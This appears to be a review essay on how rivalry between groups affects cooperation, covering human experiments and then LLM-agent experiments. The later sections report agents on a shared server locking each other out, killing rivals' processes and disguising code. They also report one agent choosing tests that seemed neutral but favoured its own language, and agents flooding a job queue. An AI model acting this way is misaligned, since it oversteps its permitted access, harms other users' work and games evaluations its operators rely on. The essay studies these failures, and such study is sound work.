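In *How Alliances Form and Conflict Ensues*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) let groups of four decide who would harm whom, a choice the researchers made in the experiments above. For about a minute and a half, members could make or remove friendly and hostile links, and only the final network counted for payment. Many groups ended either with everyone on friendly terms or with three members attacking the fourth and dividing that person's resources, at some cost to themselves. In the groups that ended with a victim, the victim was the first person attacked 73.1 per cent of the time, but whoever attacked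 first also ran a considerable risk of becoming the victim. Peace was more common when attacks cost more.

### Rival teams

Dividing people into teams changes who benefits from a win. In *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2007), two sides competed for 20 rounds, and each side was either one person or a team of four. Everyone received 1,000 points per round and could spend any number of them to raise their side's chance of winning. Every member of the winning side then got 1,000 points, including those who had spent nothing.

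Theory predicts that each side will spend 250 points, whatever its size. Selfish team members count only their own winnings, so once a team has spent 250 points, none of them gains by adding more. The researchers also ran a version in which teammates could punish each other after seeing what each had spent. Each point spent on punishment took 3 points from its target. Selfish players would never punish, so the prediction stays the same.

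The table covers the last five rounds. Losses include the cost of punishment, both to those who punished and to those they punished.

| Sides | Contest spending per side | Total losses compared with prediction | Total losses as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | 448 | 179% | 90% |
| Four against four | 642 | 257% | 32% |
| Four against four, with punishment | 1,530 | 869% | 109% |

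Without punishment, teams strayed further from the prediction than individuals did, but they wasted a smaller share of the prize, which was worth 4,000 points to a team and 1,000 to an individual. Each team member spent less, on average, than a person competing alone. The 257 per cent figure therefore does not mean that putting people into teams made them worse off. The difference in spending between teams and individuals was clear over all 20 rounds, but was no longer statistically significant in the last five.

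A team that cared about all its members' winnings would be playing for 4,000 points, and two such teams would spend 1,000 each. Teams without punishment spent about that much on average over the 20 rounds, but much less towards the end. Much of their overspending could therefore have come from willingness to help team-mates, which experimenters call cooperation in other games.

Punishment kept spending high and made losses exceed the prize. People punished team-mates who spent too little, and the biggest spenders did most of the punishing. Nobody systematically punished overspending, although it made both teams poorer. By the last five rounds, the lowest spender in a team typically spent 52 per cent as much as the highest, compared with 12 per cent in teams without punishment. If each team had bought a single token, both would still have had an even chance of winning and would have kept almost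 all their points.

When one individual raised spending against another by 100 points, the opponent typically spent about 37 points more in the next round. People also carried over about 41 per cent of any change in their own spending from one round to the next. These two effects add up to less than 100 per cent, so a rise on both sides tended to fade, as in the arms-race equation when the burden of effort outweighs the reaction to rivals. Teams facing other teams hardly reacted to each other from round to round. The pressure to keep spending came mainly from inside the team, so the high losses are weak evidence of escalation between teams. The sample was also small, with only eight pairs of teams with punishment and eight without.

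### What the spending produces

Competition between groups can also make everyone richer. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, Puurtinen and Mappes (2008) had 192 students play a public goods game in groups of four, with and without a rival group. Each student had 20 tokens per round. The multiplier was 2, so students got back half a token for each token they contributed.

In the version with competition, the researchers paired the groups and compared their total earnings. The richer group then took twice the difference from the poorer one. Each extra token contributed raised the group's total by one, which shifted the transfer by two tokens in its favor and earned the contributor another half token. Contributors now broke even on each token they gave, but they still earned less than team-mates who gave less.

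Over ten rounds, students earned an average of 333 tokens with competition and 251 without. Transfers between groups cancel out, so these earnings imply average contributions of about 13 and 5 tokens per round. Contributions stayed nearly constant with competition but declined from round to round without it. Students also reported more anger at free riders in their own group when there was a rival group, even though all students were anonymous and changed groups every round.

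The two team experiments have opposite effects on wealth because the teams' spending is wasted in one and productive in the other. Suppose two groups of four are evenly matched, and all eight people put in another 10 units. The groups remain evenly matched in both experiments, but the 80 units are lost in the contest with a fixed prize and become 160 in the public goods game. A measure of cooperation inside the groups would not show this difference, because people could be equally willing to make sacrifices for their team-mates in both cases. An operator of AI agents would face the same issue when choosing whether teams compete to fix the most bugs or to outbid each other for a fixed supply of computing time.

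The difference in earnings comes from what the spending produces, but that may not explain why people gave more. Puurtinen and Mappes' competition doubled the private return on a contribution, so even people who cared only about money had less reason to hold back. Money can't be the only reason, though, because the pairs in Stringhi and colleagues' tournament cooperated more even though winning paid nothing. Puurtinen and Mappes caution that their game only moves money from one group to another, while real conflicts can destroy resources on both sides.

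How a team combines its members' efforts also affects how much they spend. In another experiment in Sheremeta's thesis, each team had one member who valued the prize highly and two who valued it less. When the team's strength was the sum of its members' efforts, all of them spent more than predicted. When only the best effort counted, the member who valued the prize highly made most of the effort. When the team was only as strong as its weakest member, almost nobody free-rode. Teams whose members all depend on each other may therefore not need punishment to keep everyone spending.

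### Joining former rivals

Rivalry can also affect how two groups later work together. Beekman, Cheung and Levely (2014), in *The Effect of Conflict History on Cooperation Within and Between Groups*, studied 300 people in groups of three. Most groups first competed against another group for a fixed prize, then played a public goods game with either their former rival or a new group. Members divided 100 tokens per round between themselves, a fund for their own group and a joint fund for both groups. The other groups played this game without competing first.

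The joint fund multiplied contributions by either two or three before sharing them among all six people. The multiplier for a group's own fund was always 1.5.

| Earlier contest | Joint fund's multiplier | Tokens to own group's fund | Tokens to joint fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7.7 | 33.2 |
| Against a different group | 2 | 10.1 | 41.6 |
| Against the same group | 2 | 15.0 | 38.6 |
| Against a different group | 3 | 5.4 | 58.5 |
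| Against the same group | 3 | 7.5 | 44.5 |

With the lower multiplier, people who joined a former rival gave about twice as much to their own group's fund as people who had never competed. Most of the extra money came from what they would otherwise have kept, and they did not give less to the joint fund.

Past rivalry mattered more when cooperation between the groups was more valuable. With the higher multiplier, people gave significantly more to a joint fund shared with a new group, but not to one shared with a former rival. People paired with a former rival group earned an average of 193 tokens per round, compared with 220 for those paired with a new group. The difference in giving between the two conditions was only borderline significant, with ten pairs of groups in each. If it is real, an operator who merges pools after letting them compete could lose some of the benefit of linking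 them, and might do better to join pools that haven't competed with each other.

### Repetition and group competition together

Efferson and colleagues' super-additive cooperation hypothesis concerns how cooperation evolves, not the immediate effect of a contest. They argue that repeated interactions and competition between groups may each do little for cooperation alone but a lot together, more than the sum of their separate effects. Researchers have since also tested the idea with LLM agents.

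Repeated meetings could support cooperation if people return each other's favours, but cooperation can still decline if they return them only partially. Efferson and colleagues allowed for a behaviour that many earlier models left out, which they call ambiguous reciprocity: giving more than a stingy partner but less than a generous one. Suppose two people take turns giving up to 10 units, and each responds with 1 unit plus half of what the other last gave. If one starts with 10, the next gifts are 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and giving eventually settles at 2.

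Competition between groups also has weaknesses. Cooperative groups can become too similar for selection to distinguish between them, and they may compete mainly against each other, so a cooperative group loses whatever the outcome. When the researchers combined the two mechanisms, group competition limited the damage from ambiguous reciprocity. The strategies that evolved often returned favours generously within the group but responded uncooperatively to outsiders.

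An experiment in Papua New Guinea tested this hypothesis by having people deal with partners from their own group and from another group. Like the strategies in the models, people showed cooperative reciprocity towards insiders and uncooperative reciprocity towards outsiders. This fits the hypothesis, but the experimenters could not assign people different evolutionary histories, so other explanations, such as local norms about how to treat outsiders, could also produce this pattern.

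Puurtinen and Mappes found that competition raised cooperation even though groups changed every round. This need not contradict the hypothesis, because their competition immediately changed what a contribution earned, whereas Efferson and colleagues ask which dispositions would spread over generations. Abbink and colleagues kept the same people together and had their teams compete throughout, so they can't separate the effect of repetition from that of rivalry either. A single experiment could test this directly by varying both whether partners change and whether groups have a rival.

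### Collisions between similar rivals

In *Escalation of competition into conflict in competitive networks of Formula One drivers* (2018), Piezunka, Lee and colleagues studied a rivalry with much higher stakes than laboratory contests, which cost people a few dollars and injure nobody. They used race records from 1970 to 2014 to build a changing network of who had finished ahead of whom. Two drivers were more likely to collide on the track if they had similar positions in this network, meaning that they tended to beat and lose to the same people.

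The researchers propose that two drivers with almost the same record are uncertain of their relative standing, which gives both a reason to fight over it. Competition for adjacent places in the official standings did not fully explain the link between similarity and collisions. The link was concentrated among drivers of similar age and in safe weather. If the collisions were only accidents, the link should have been at least as strong in bad weather.

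Still, nobody assigned the drivers their positions in the network. Drivers with similar records often have equally fast cars and spend more time close together on the track, which gives them more chances to collide. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but can't eliminate it. The collision records also don't show who caused a collision, whether it was deliberate or whether it answered an earlier provocation, so they can't establish the sequence of moves needed to identify escalation. Because all the drivers raced in the same championship, the study cannot show whether dividing them into separate competitions would have prevented any collisions.

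## Language-model agents in games on networks and in groups

In experiments so far, LLM agents have responded less to the layout of a network than to the size of their group, the goals in their instructions and the behaviour they have observed. Researchers have put them on grids and irregular networks, in random groups of 4 and 64, and in rival teams. None of these experiments compares sealed pools with a linked network while keeping everything else the same.

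### Models in place of students

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) reran the large experiment on Spanish students, with LLM agents in place of the students. They kept the payoffs, the grid of 625 players and the irregular network of 604. In each round, each agent read what its neighbours had just chosen and earned, then made one choice that applied to all of them. The researchers called the two options green and brown to make the models less likely to recognise a prisoner's dilemma from their training.

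They first tested the grid with nine open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Cooperation differed greatly between models, and it also differed between some models and modified versions that had lost part of their safety training. The researchers chose a version of Meta's Llama 4 for the remaining tests because its average cooperation was closest to the students'. Its fit on the grid is therefore weak evidence that it behaves like people, and the irregular network is a fairer test.

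The table gives average cooperation in per cent. The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| Network | Students: average | Students: spread | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8 | 17.0 | 29.1 | 6.9 |
| Irregular, fixed neighbours | 40.5 | 15.8 | 31.4 | 14.8 |
| Grid, new neighbours every round | 29.2 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 4.7 |
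| Irregular, new neighbours every round | 32.2 | 20.9 | 36.1 | 8.9 |

As in the human experiment, cooperation among the Llama 4 agents fell early, levelled off and was about the same on both fixed networks. But on the irregular network, students cooperated about 8 points less when their neighbours kept changing, whereas the Llama agents cooperated about 5 points more. The researchers plot a single run for each network, so some of that gap could be chance.

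The agents also varied much less than the students in how often they cooperated. On the grid, a student one standard deviation above the average cooperated 54 per cent of the time, and a student one standard deviation below it cooperated 20 per cent of the time. For the Llama agents, the figures were 36 and 22 per cent.

The decision rules differed even more. The researchers measured how likely players were to cooperate after cooperating and after defecting, given how many of their neighbours had cooperated. For grid players who had just cooperated, Llama 4's probabilities differed from people's by 39 percentage points on average. For those who had just defected, the difference was 22 points, and the agents responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people.

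Very different rules can produce the same average cooperation rate. The moody players in the earlier example settle at about 23 per cent. A second population could ignore its neighbours and cooperate at random 23 per cent of the time. If we surround one player from each population with neighbours who always cooperate, the moody player's rate rises to 33 per cent and the other's stays at 23. Someone who knew only the averages could not predict how an agent's cooperation rate would change if it moved to a more cooperative pool.

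Some of the students may have played at random, so the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with programs that played randomly. This reduced the error after cooperation on the grid from 39 points to 25, which is still large. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that such simulations cannot currently replace experiments on people. Nor can an operator assume that LLM agents will respond to a boundary as people do.

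### Shortcuts and hubs

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) compared more kinds of network and concluded that shortcuts between distant agents spread exploitation. The experiment had 50 agents with about four links each. In the regular network, every agent had exactly four. Qiu made two small-world networks by linking agents in a ring to their nearest neighbours, then creating shortcuts by redirecting some of the links at random, a tenth of them in one network and half in the other. Qiu also tested a scale-free network with a few hubs.

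The agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 20 rounds and could treat each neighbour differently, unlike the players in most of the human experiments. Qiu reports the share of links on which both agents cooperated, so a link with only one cooperator counts as zero. The agents in the first five rows of the table ran on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and those in the last two ran on other small models.

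| Run | Regular | A tenth of links redirected | Half of links redirected | Scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, first run | 47.8% | 45.6% | 36.7% | 42.0% |
| 50 agents, second run | 64.6% | 62.7% | 58.1% | 54.5% |
| 50 agents, third run | 52.1% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 45.5% |
| 100 agents | 55.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| 300 agents | 55.0% | 49.8% | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 14.3% | 14.0% | 13.2% | 18.2% |
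| Qwen 2.5 | 6.3% | 5.7% | 5.1% | 6.3% |

In every row, cooperation fell as Qiu redirected more links, which would be unlikely if the layout made no difference. The size of the effect is much less certain. In the three runs with 50 agents, the regular network scored 4 to 11 points higher than the network with half its links redirected. The regular network's score varied by 17 points across the same runs, which differed in their random links and in how personalities were assigned to agents.

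Qiu argues that clusters protect cooperators and shortcuts let exploiters in. On this explanation, the most clustered network should do best, but by Qiu's own measurements the regular network was the least clustered of the four. Two neighbours of the same agent were linked to each other about 9 per cent of the time in the regular network, compared with 34 per cent in the network with a tenth of its links redirected. Agents in the regular network were also closer together, an average of 3.0 steps apart compared with 3.6, so it already had plenty of shortcuts.

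In the regular network, all agents have the same number of links. Redirecting links makes these numbers unequal, and they are even more unequal in a scale-free network. This pattern fits most of the rankings for Llama, but Qiu did not test whether it explains them. Theory predicts that tight clusters can reduce cooperation in a snowdrift game, but this regular network had hardly any. That matters for the claim that regular networks did better than random ones in that game.

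The personality prompts had a much larger effect than the layout. Each agent received one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, each classed as either "thinking" or "feeling", and knew its opponents' types. When pairs of agents played outside any network, feeling types cooperated 76 per cent of the time and thinking types 22 per cent. Several feeling-type descriptions told the agent that it valued harmony and cooperation, so the difference partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

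The same problem affects Qiu's finding that hubs determine how much the whole scale-free network cooperates. Giving the five best-connected agents a warm, sociable personality raised cooperation from 43.8 to 67.5 per cent, while a commanding personality lowered it to 28.0 per cent. In another run, warm hubs raised cooperation only from 49.2 to 54.8 per cent. Hubs also have a large share of the links, so their own choices change the average even if no other agent reacts.

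The agents' knowledge of their neighbours also mattered more than the network's layout. When Qiu removed the line telling agents how many of their neighbours had just cooperated, cooperation fell from about 45 per cent to about 25 per cent on all the networks. Removing the record of what two opponents had done to each other barely changed cooperation. An agent that ignores this record can't return a favour or retaliate, so the results may not apply to stronger models that do use it.

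### When successful strategies spread

Neither of these experiments let successful agents spread their strategies, which drives cooperation in the evolutionary models. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, added this step. Twelve agents met in random pairs. In each pair, a donor decided how much of its resources to give up, and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met again, but donors could see what a recipient had last given, what the recipient's earlier partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

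Over ten such generations, cooperation rose in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fell in all five runs with GPT-4o and showed little lasting improvement with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The three Claude runs in which cooperation rose started with average donations of 50, 53 and 54 per cent, and the other two started with 44 and 47. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs some minimum initial generosity to avoid a collapse in cooperation.

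These runs were in effect five sealed pools of twelve agents, and they ended up very different despite having the same model and instructions. In the theoretical models, rare copying between pools could let the successful ones spread their strategies. Vallinder and Hughes didn't test this, but they suggest trying subsets of agents that mostly interact with each other. They did find that cooperation improved when donors had more information. When donors could see only one step back instead of three, Claude's cooperation rose less and Gemini's gains disappeared.

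Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used a similar method to compare groups of different sizes. Calling a model for every choice by hundreds of agents would be expensive, so they had the models write programs that would play for them:

1. The researchers described a game to a model and asked for a strategy in words. Half the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy that put the group first, and half for a "Selfish" one, using four synonyms for each.
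2. The same model turned the strategy into Python code. The researchers collected 512 programs for each combination of game, model and attitude, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.
3. In a simulation, 512 users each had a model and an attitude, and a matching program played for them. The users formed random groups of 4, or of 64 in a separate experiment, until each had played four games of 20 rounds. The programs could see how many others had cooperated, but not who.
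4. Each user then compared earnings with a random other user from the whole population and might copy that user's model and attitude. The chance was 50 per cent if they had earned the same and at most 73 per cent if the other had earned more.
5. Users who switched received a new program of the matching kind. A few switched at random. The process ran for 2,000 generations, and the researchers repeated it 100 times.

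In the public goods game, each member of the group received an equal share of twice the total contributions. In the collective risk game, everyone received 2 units if at least half the group gave up 1 unit each. In the resource game, users took either a modest or a double share of a stock that regrew. The table shows the last 100 generations. Welfare runs from 0 per cent for the worst possible total payoff to 100 per cent for the best.

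| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the public goods game, welfare equals the cooperation rate, so cooperation almost vanished in the large groups. In the risk game, the large groups hardly ever reached the target, since they scored 23 per cent and a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 24 per cent. A score can fall below that level because contributions are wasted when a group misses the target, and the lowest possible score goes to a group that falls one contributor short.

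The incentives changed with group size, as they would between pools of three and one group of twelve, so these results do not show that dividing a population makes its agents more cooperative. In the public goods game, a contributor's own return on each unit falls from 0.5 in a group of four to about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss on each unit contributed is almost twice as large in the larger group.

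The other two games have the same problem. If everyone else in the risk game contributes half the time, one user's choice has a 37.5 per cent chance of deciding whether a group of four reaches its target, and about a 10 per cent chance in a group of 64. In the resource game, a user who holds back can expect roughly a quarter of the benefit in the small group and a sixty-fourth in the large one.

The small groups also weren't pools in the sense used so far, because they broke up after every game and users could copy anyone in the population. In the evolutionary models, selection never favours unconditional helping when agents interact in small groups but can copy anyone in the population. Willis and colleagues suggest that Collective users survived through group selection, because some small groups happened to consist entirely of Collective users and earned a great deal.

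One of their checks counts against this explanation. When users played 16 games per generation instead of four, lucky groupings should have mattered less to their total earnings. Yet welfare in groups of four stayed almost the same, at 63, 57 and 90 per cent, and so did the share of Collective users.

The programs' reactions to each other probably explain more of the difference in welfare. A typical Collective program written by GPT keeps cooperating as long as at least half the group cooperated in the previous round. Suppose 40 per cent of users have such programs and the rest never cooperate. Then 52 per cent of random groups of four contain enough cooperators to sustain cooperation, but only about 7 per cent of groups of 64 do. Free riders still earn more than cooperators within each group, so this does not explain why Collective users survive.

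The choice of model also mattered. In the resource game, 84 per cent of users in groups of four ended up with Gemini, about half of them with the Selfish attitude. Gemini's Selfish programs also preserved the resource in groups that small, so the 91 per cent welfare did not depend on users choosing to be Collective. But in groups of 64, Gemini's Collective programs achieved only about half the possible welfare even when everyone used them. An operator could catch such failures before deployment by running the programs in groups of the intended size.

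The simulation leaves out communication and reputation, and the models can't reconsider during a game. Willis and colleagues present it as a guide to possible risks, not as a forecast. It gives good reason to worry about large anonymous groups in which one agent's restraint makes little difference. Such groups can form as easily in a large sealed pool as in a linked network.

### Rival teams

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested whether repeated play and rivalry between groups support cooperation better together than separately, as Efferson and colleagues propose for humans. Six agents played a prisoner's dilemma in three kinds of tournament, two of which split the agents into two teams of three. All six agents in a tournament used the same model, and the researchers ran each kind of tournament five times per model.

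The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, with the percentage on the first move of a match in brackets.

| Tournament | Opponents | Goal in the instructions | Qwen3 | Phi-4 | Cogito |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | All five others | Highest personal score | 22 (27) | 21 (29) | 50 (61) |
| Group competition | Three members of the other team | Highest group score | 23 (26) | 13 (29) | 59 (71) |
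| Both | All five others | Highest group and personal score | 32 (39) | 43 (43) | 55 (65) |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined tournament, as the hypothesis predicts, but Cogito cooperated most when it met only rivals. Cogito also did worse than the others on questions about the rules and the state of the game, and Tonini and Galke suggest that it understood the game less well.

But the goal changed with the structure of the tournament, and that alone could explain the increase. Two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got 5 while the cooperator got nothing. Cooperating with a team-mate always gives the team a higher total than defecting. The pair earns 6 points instead of 5 if the team-mate cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the team-mate defects. Team-mates that care only about the team's score therefore face no dilemma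 when they meet each other.

Six of the 15 matches in the combined tournament were between team-mates, while the group competition had no such matches. Suppose that Phi-4 cooperated with rivals 13 per cent of the time in both tournaments and that all matches were equally long. Cooperating with team-mates 88 per cent of the time would then produce the overall rate of 43 per cent. Tonini and Galke report more cooperation within teams than between them, especially for Phi-4. The result may therefore show that agents help those whose points count towards their goal, with no additional effect from rivalry.

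First moves seem to offer a cleaner test because the researchers hid the opponent's identity until the second round. However, an unknown opponent could be a team-mate in the combined tournament but not in the group competition. Pairs could also play several rounds in all three tournaments, so none tested rivalry without repeated play.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported margins suggest. The 95 per cent interval for Qwen3 in the combined tournament is only 29 to 34 per cent, which is very narrow for five tournaments. The calculation probably treats choices within the same tournament as independent. A better experiment would keep the schedule of matches the same and vary the goal separately from the presence of a rival team.

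### Whether group names create bias

Operators often name their pools. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, and found that a group's name does little to make agents favour their own side when being generous means giving something up. Agents were influenced much more by what they had seen their groups do.

Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log recorded who had given what to whom. The agents then made separate one-off decisions, with or without the log and the group names. Favouritism is the points an agent gave to its own group minus the points it gave to the other.

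Earlier studies had agents give away points they couldn't keep. When Chen did the same with GPT-4.1 mini, the names alone produced 6.2 points of favouritism, and the log added almost nothing. When agents could keep points, the effect of the names fell to 1.8 points and the log added 3.8. In all 12 OpenAI models where the names had a substantial effect, that effect fell, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. The log increased favouritism in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, even towards strangers who merely carried the group's name.

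Chen then replaced the logs with invented ones to find out what the agents were responding to. The table shows the resulting favouritism for four of the models. The agents could keep points, and the final choice did not show the group names, although the agents could work out who belonged to which group from the log.

| Behaviour in the invented log | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
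|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favours itself | 6.0 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Everyone divides points equally | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The agent's own group favours the other | −5.0 | −9.0 | −6.7 | −3.2 |
| Each group favours itself, but the team-mate on offer was stingy and the outsider generous | 4.3 | −8.9 | −7.5 | −4.0 |

Most of the models copied the behaviour in the log, whichever side it favoured, but Opus hardly copied favouritism towards its own group. In the last row, Astra, Terra and Opus rewarded the generous outsider, while GPT-4.1 mini favoured its own group. Eleven of the OpenAI models gave more weight to the individual's record than to the group, and the four smallest did the opposite.

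A group name can still start the process when agents create the log themselves, because an agent that gives its own group slightly more sets an example for the others. Astra divided points equally in 590 of 592 choices, which kept its log free of favouritism. But it readily followed an invented log that showed favouritism, so its fairness might not last in a pool with less even-handed agents.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Putting the same instructions into plain prose eliminated the log's effect on GPT-4.1 mini. Chen therefore makes the strong claim only for the nine models that showed favouritism under all four wordings.

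Smaller groups produced more history-based favouritism in GPT-4.1 mini. The log increased favouritism by almost 6 points with two groups of two and by 3.5 with two groups of nine, perhaps because agents found it harder to work out who belonged to which group when the groups were large. Small pools that can see each other's records might therefore show more favouritism than large ones. When Chen hid the group names and gave the candidates new aliases, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. An operator could use the same method, though it would also prevent agents from rewarding individuals for good behaviour.

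Chen also wrote logs in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. This increased favouritism in some models and reduced it in others. When members of the agent's own group mistreated it, most models kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points instead of giving more to the other group. The agents could withhold points but not take them from others, so the experiment could not show whether they would have escalated if they could retaliate.

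Chen's agents could also change groups. Few accepted an open offer to move to a richer group. When that group invited them, nearly all the GPT-4o agents moved, but hardly any agents running stronger models did. After moving, agents running 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured strangers with their new group's name over strangers with the old one. Some models kept rewarding former team-mates who had been generous to them, while others switched all their giving to the new group. An operator who moves agents between pools could therefore quickly change how they treat strangers, but would have to test whether they still favour former team-mates.

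## AI agents sharing a workplace, a market or a scarce resource

LLM agents have sabotaged each other on a shared server, flooded a shared job queue and fixed prices in a shared market. Separating them would remove some of these problems and create others. An agent with its own server has no other agents there to sabotage. But if a job queue is split in two, one half can sit idle while the other overflows, and a seller alone in a market has no competitor to hold its prices down.

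### Three agents on one server

Chen's agents could withhold points from each other but couldn't take them away. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what happened when agents could do real damage. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Each agent had its own machine, but the program ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. The researchers gave them four hours per episode and ran 120 episodes with each model.

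Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of the machine, ran programs that kept shutting down their rivals' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. The attacks grew more aggressive as the agents responded to each other, which makes this the clearest case of competitive escalation among LLM agents so far. In contest theory, such a race eventually stops because further effort is no longer worthwhile, but these agents gave up almost nothing by attacking again.

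How the runs ended depended on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent shut the others out by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs (about 118 of 120). In other runs, all but one of the agents gave up.

In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 that ended in a truce, one agent had first won by force and only later reversed what it had done. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action faster.

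Some truces also ended with agents abandoning what their users had asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which language performed best and let the winner keep the program. One agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers then conceded, which ended the fight. An operator who counted only truces would see these runs as complete successes.

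Anthropic did not repeat the experiment with a separate server for each agent. If each agent had its own copy of the program and couldn't reach the others, all three could finish the job and there would be nothing to fight over. That result would be easy to predict, and it wouldn't show whether the shared machine or the conflicting instructions caused the trouble. Two other comparisons would reveal more:

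- Three agents could share the server but all have the same target language. Any sabotage would then come from sharing a workplace, since their goals would be compatible.
- Three agents could have separate servers but know that only one version would go into use. If they tried to break into each other's servers, competition for a single place would be enough to start a conflict.

Separate servers don't solve the problem for an operator who needs one program in one language, because somebody still has to choose between the three versions. Limiting what each agent may do on the shared machine could help more. One Mythos Preview agent considered locking the others out because it had full administrative control, which few jobs of this kind require.

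Agents don't always harm each other when they have the chance. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) had five agents on small models choose from twelve paid jobs a day. In one version, an agent could pay a small fee to make a job worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only one agent ever did this, four times across all the runs. The agents had little to gain from sabotage, because there were more jobs than agents and ruining a job didn't help the saboteur with its own work. On Anthropic's server, by contrast, no agent could finish its job while a rival kept undoing its work.

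In an earlier wargame study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight LLM agents played rival nations. All five models tested showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict. Every nation could deal with every other, and the researchers never divided them into blocs, so the study can't show how a boundary between groups would have affected escalation.

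### Working together and keeping apart

Anthropic compared linked agents with independent ones in a task without conflicting goals. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. The independent agents worked alone on sections of code chosen in advance. The table shows the results for Mythos Preview, with rates calculated from the reported totals. A token is a word or part of a word that the model processes.

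| | Independent agents | Agents with a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Flaws per million tokens, main code only | 3.2 | About 5 |

About half of the flaws found by the group linked through a forum were in parts of the projects that the independent agents had not been told to search. Excluding those, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The linked group was also free to choose where to search and ran for much longer, so its larger total is weak evidence for linking agents. Linking had some benefits, since agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, but the independent agents found nine flaws that the group missed.

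Agents can also separate themselves, as some did in another experiment, where groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared codebase. In larger groups, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the game, and the drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Agents on these two models worked on the same files, produced conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted.

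These voluntary boundaries reduced conflict, but all the games were bad, so there is no sign that the boundaries led to better work. Telling agents which teams to form or putting one of them in charge didn't make much difference either.

A forum also doesn't guarantee that agents use what others know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the decisive facts among them. The agents could communicate openly. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time, while groups on the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

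Copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to make the same mistakes, even in separate pools. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their copy of the code the same name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

### When everyone wants the same slot

Similar agents cause particular trouble when they compete for a scarce resource. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. Without a way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

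This resembles a lottery contest in which each extra entry takes almost no effort. If an agent's chance of a slot depends on its share of the requests, each agent gains by asking more often, although the number of slots never changes. A separate queue with a guaranteed number of slots for each agent would remove that incentive. Limiting how often each agent may ask would have much the same effect without dividing the queue. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but warns that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

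Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied a simpler version of the problem. In each round, *N* agents decide separately whether to request one unit of a resource with capacity *C*. If no more than *C* agents request a unit, they each win a point and the others lose one. If more than *C* do, the system is overloaded and only the agents that made no request win. Economists call this the El Farol problem, after a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't too crowded.

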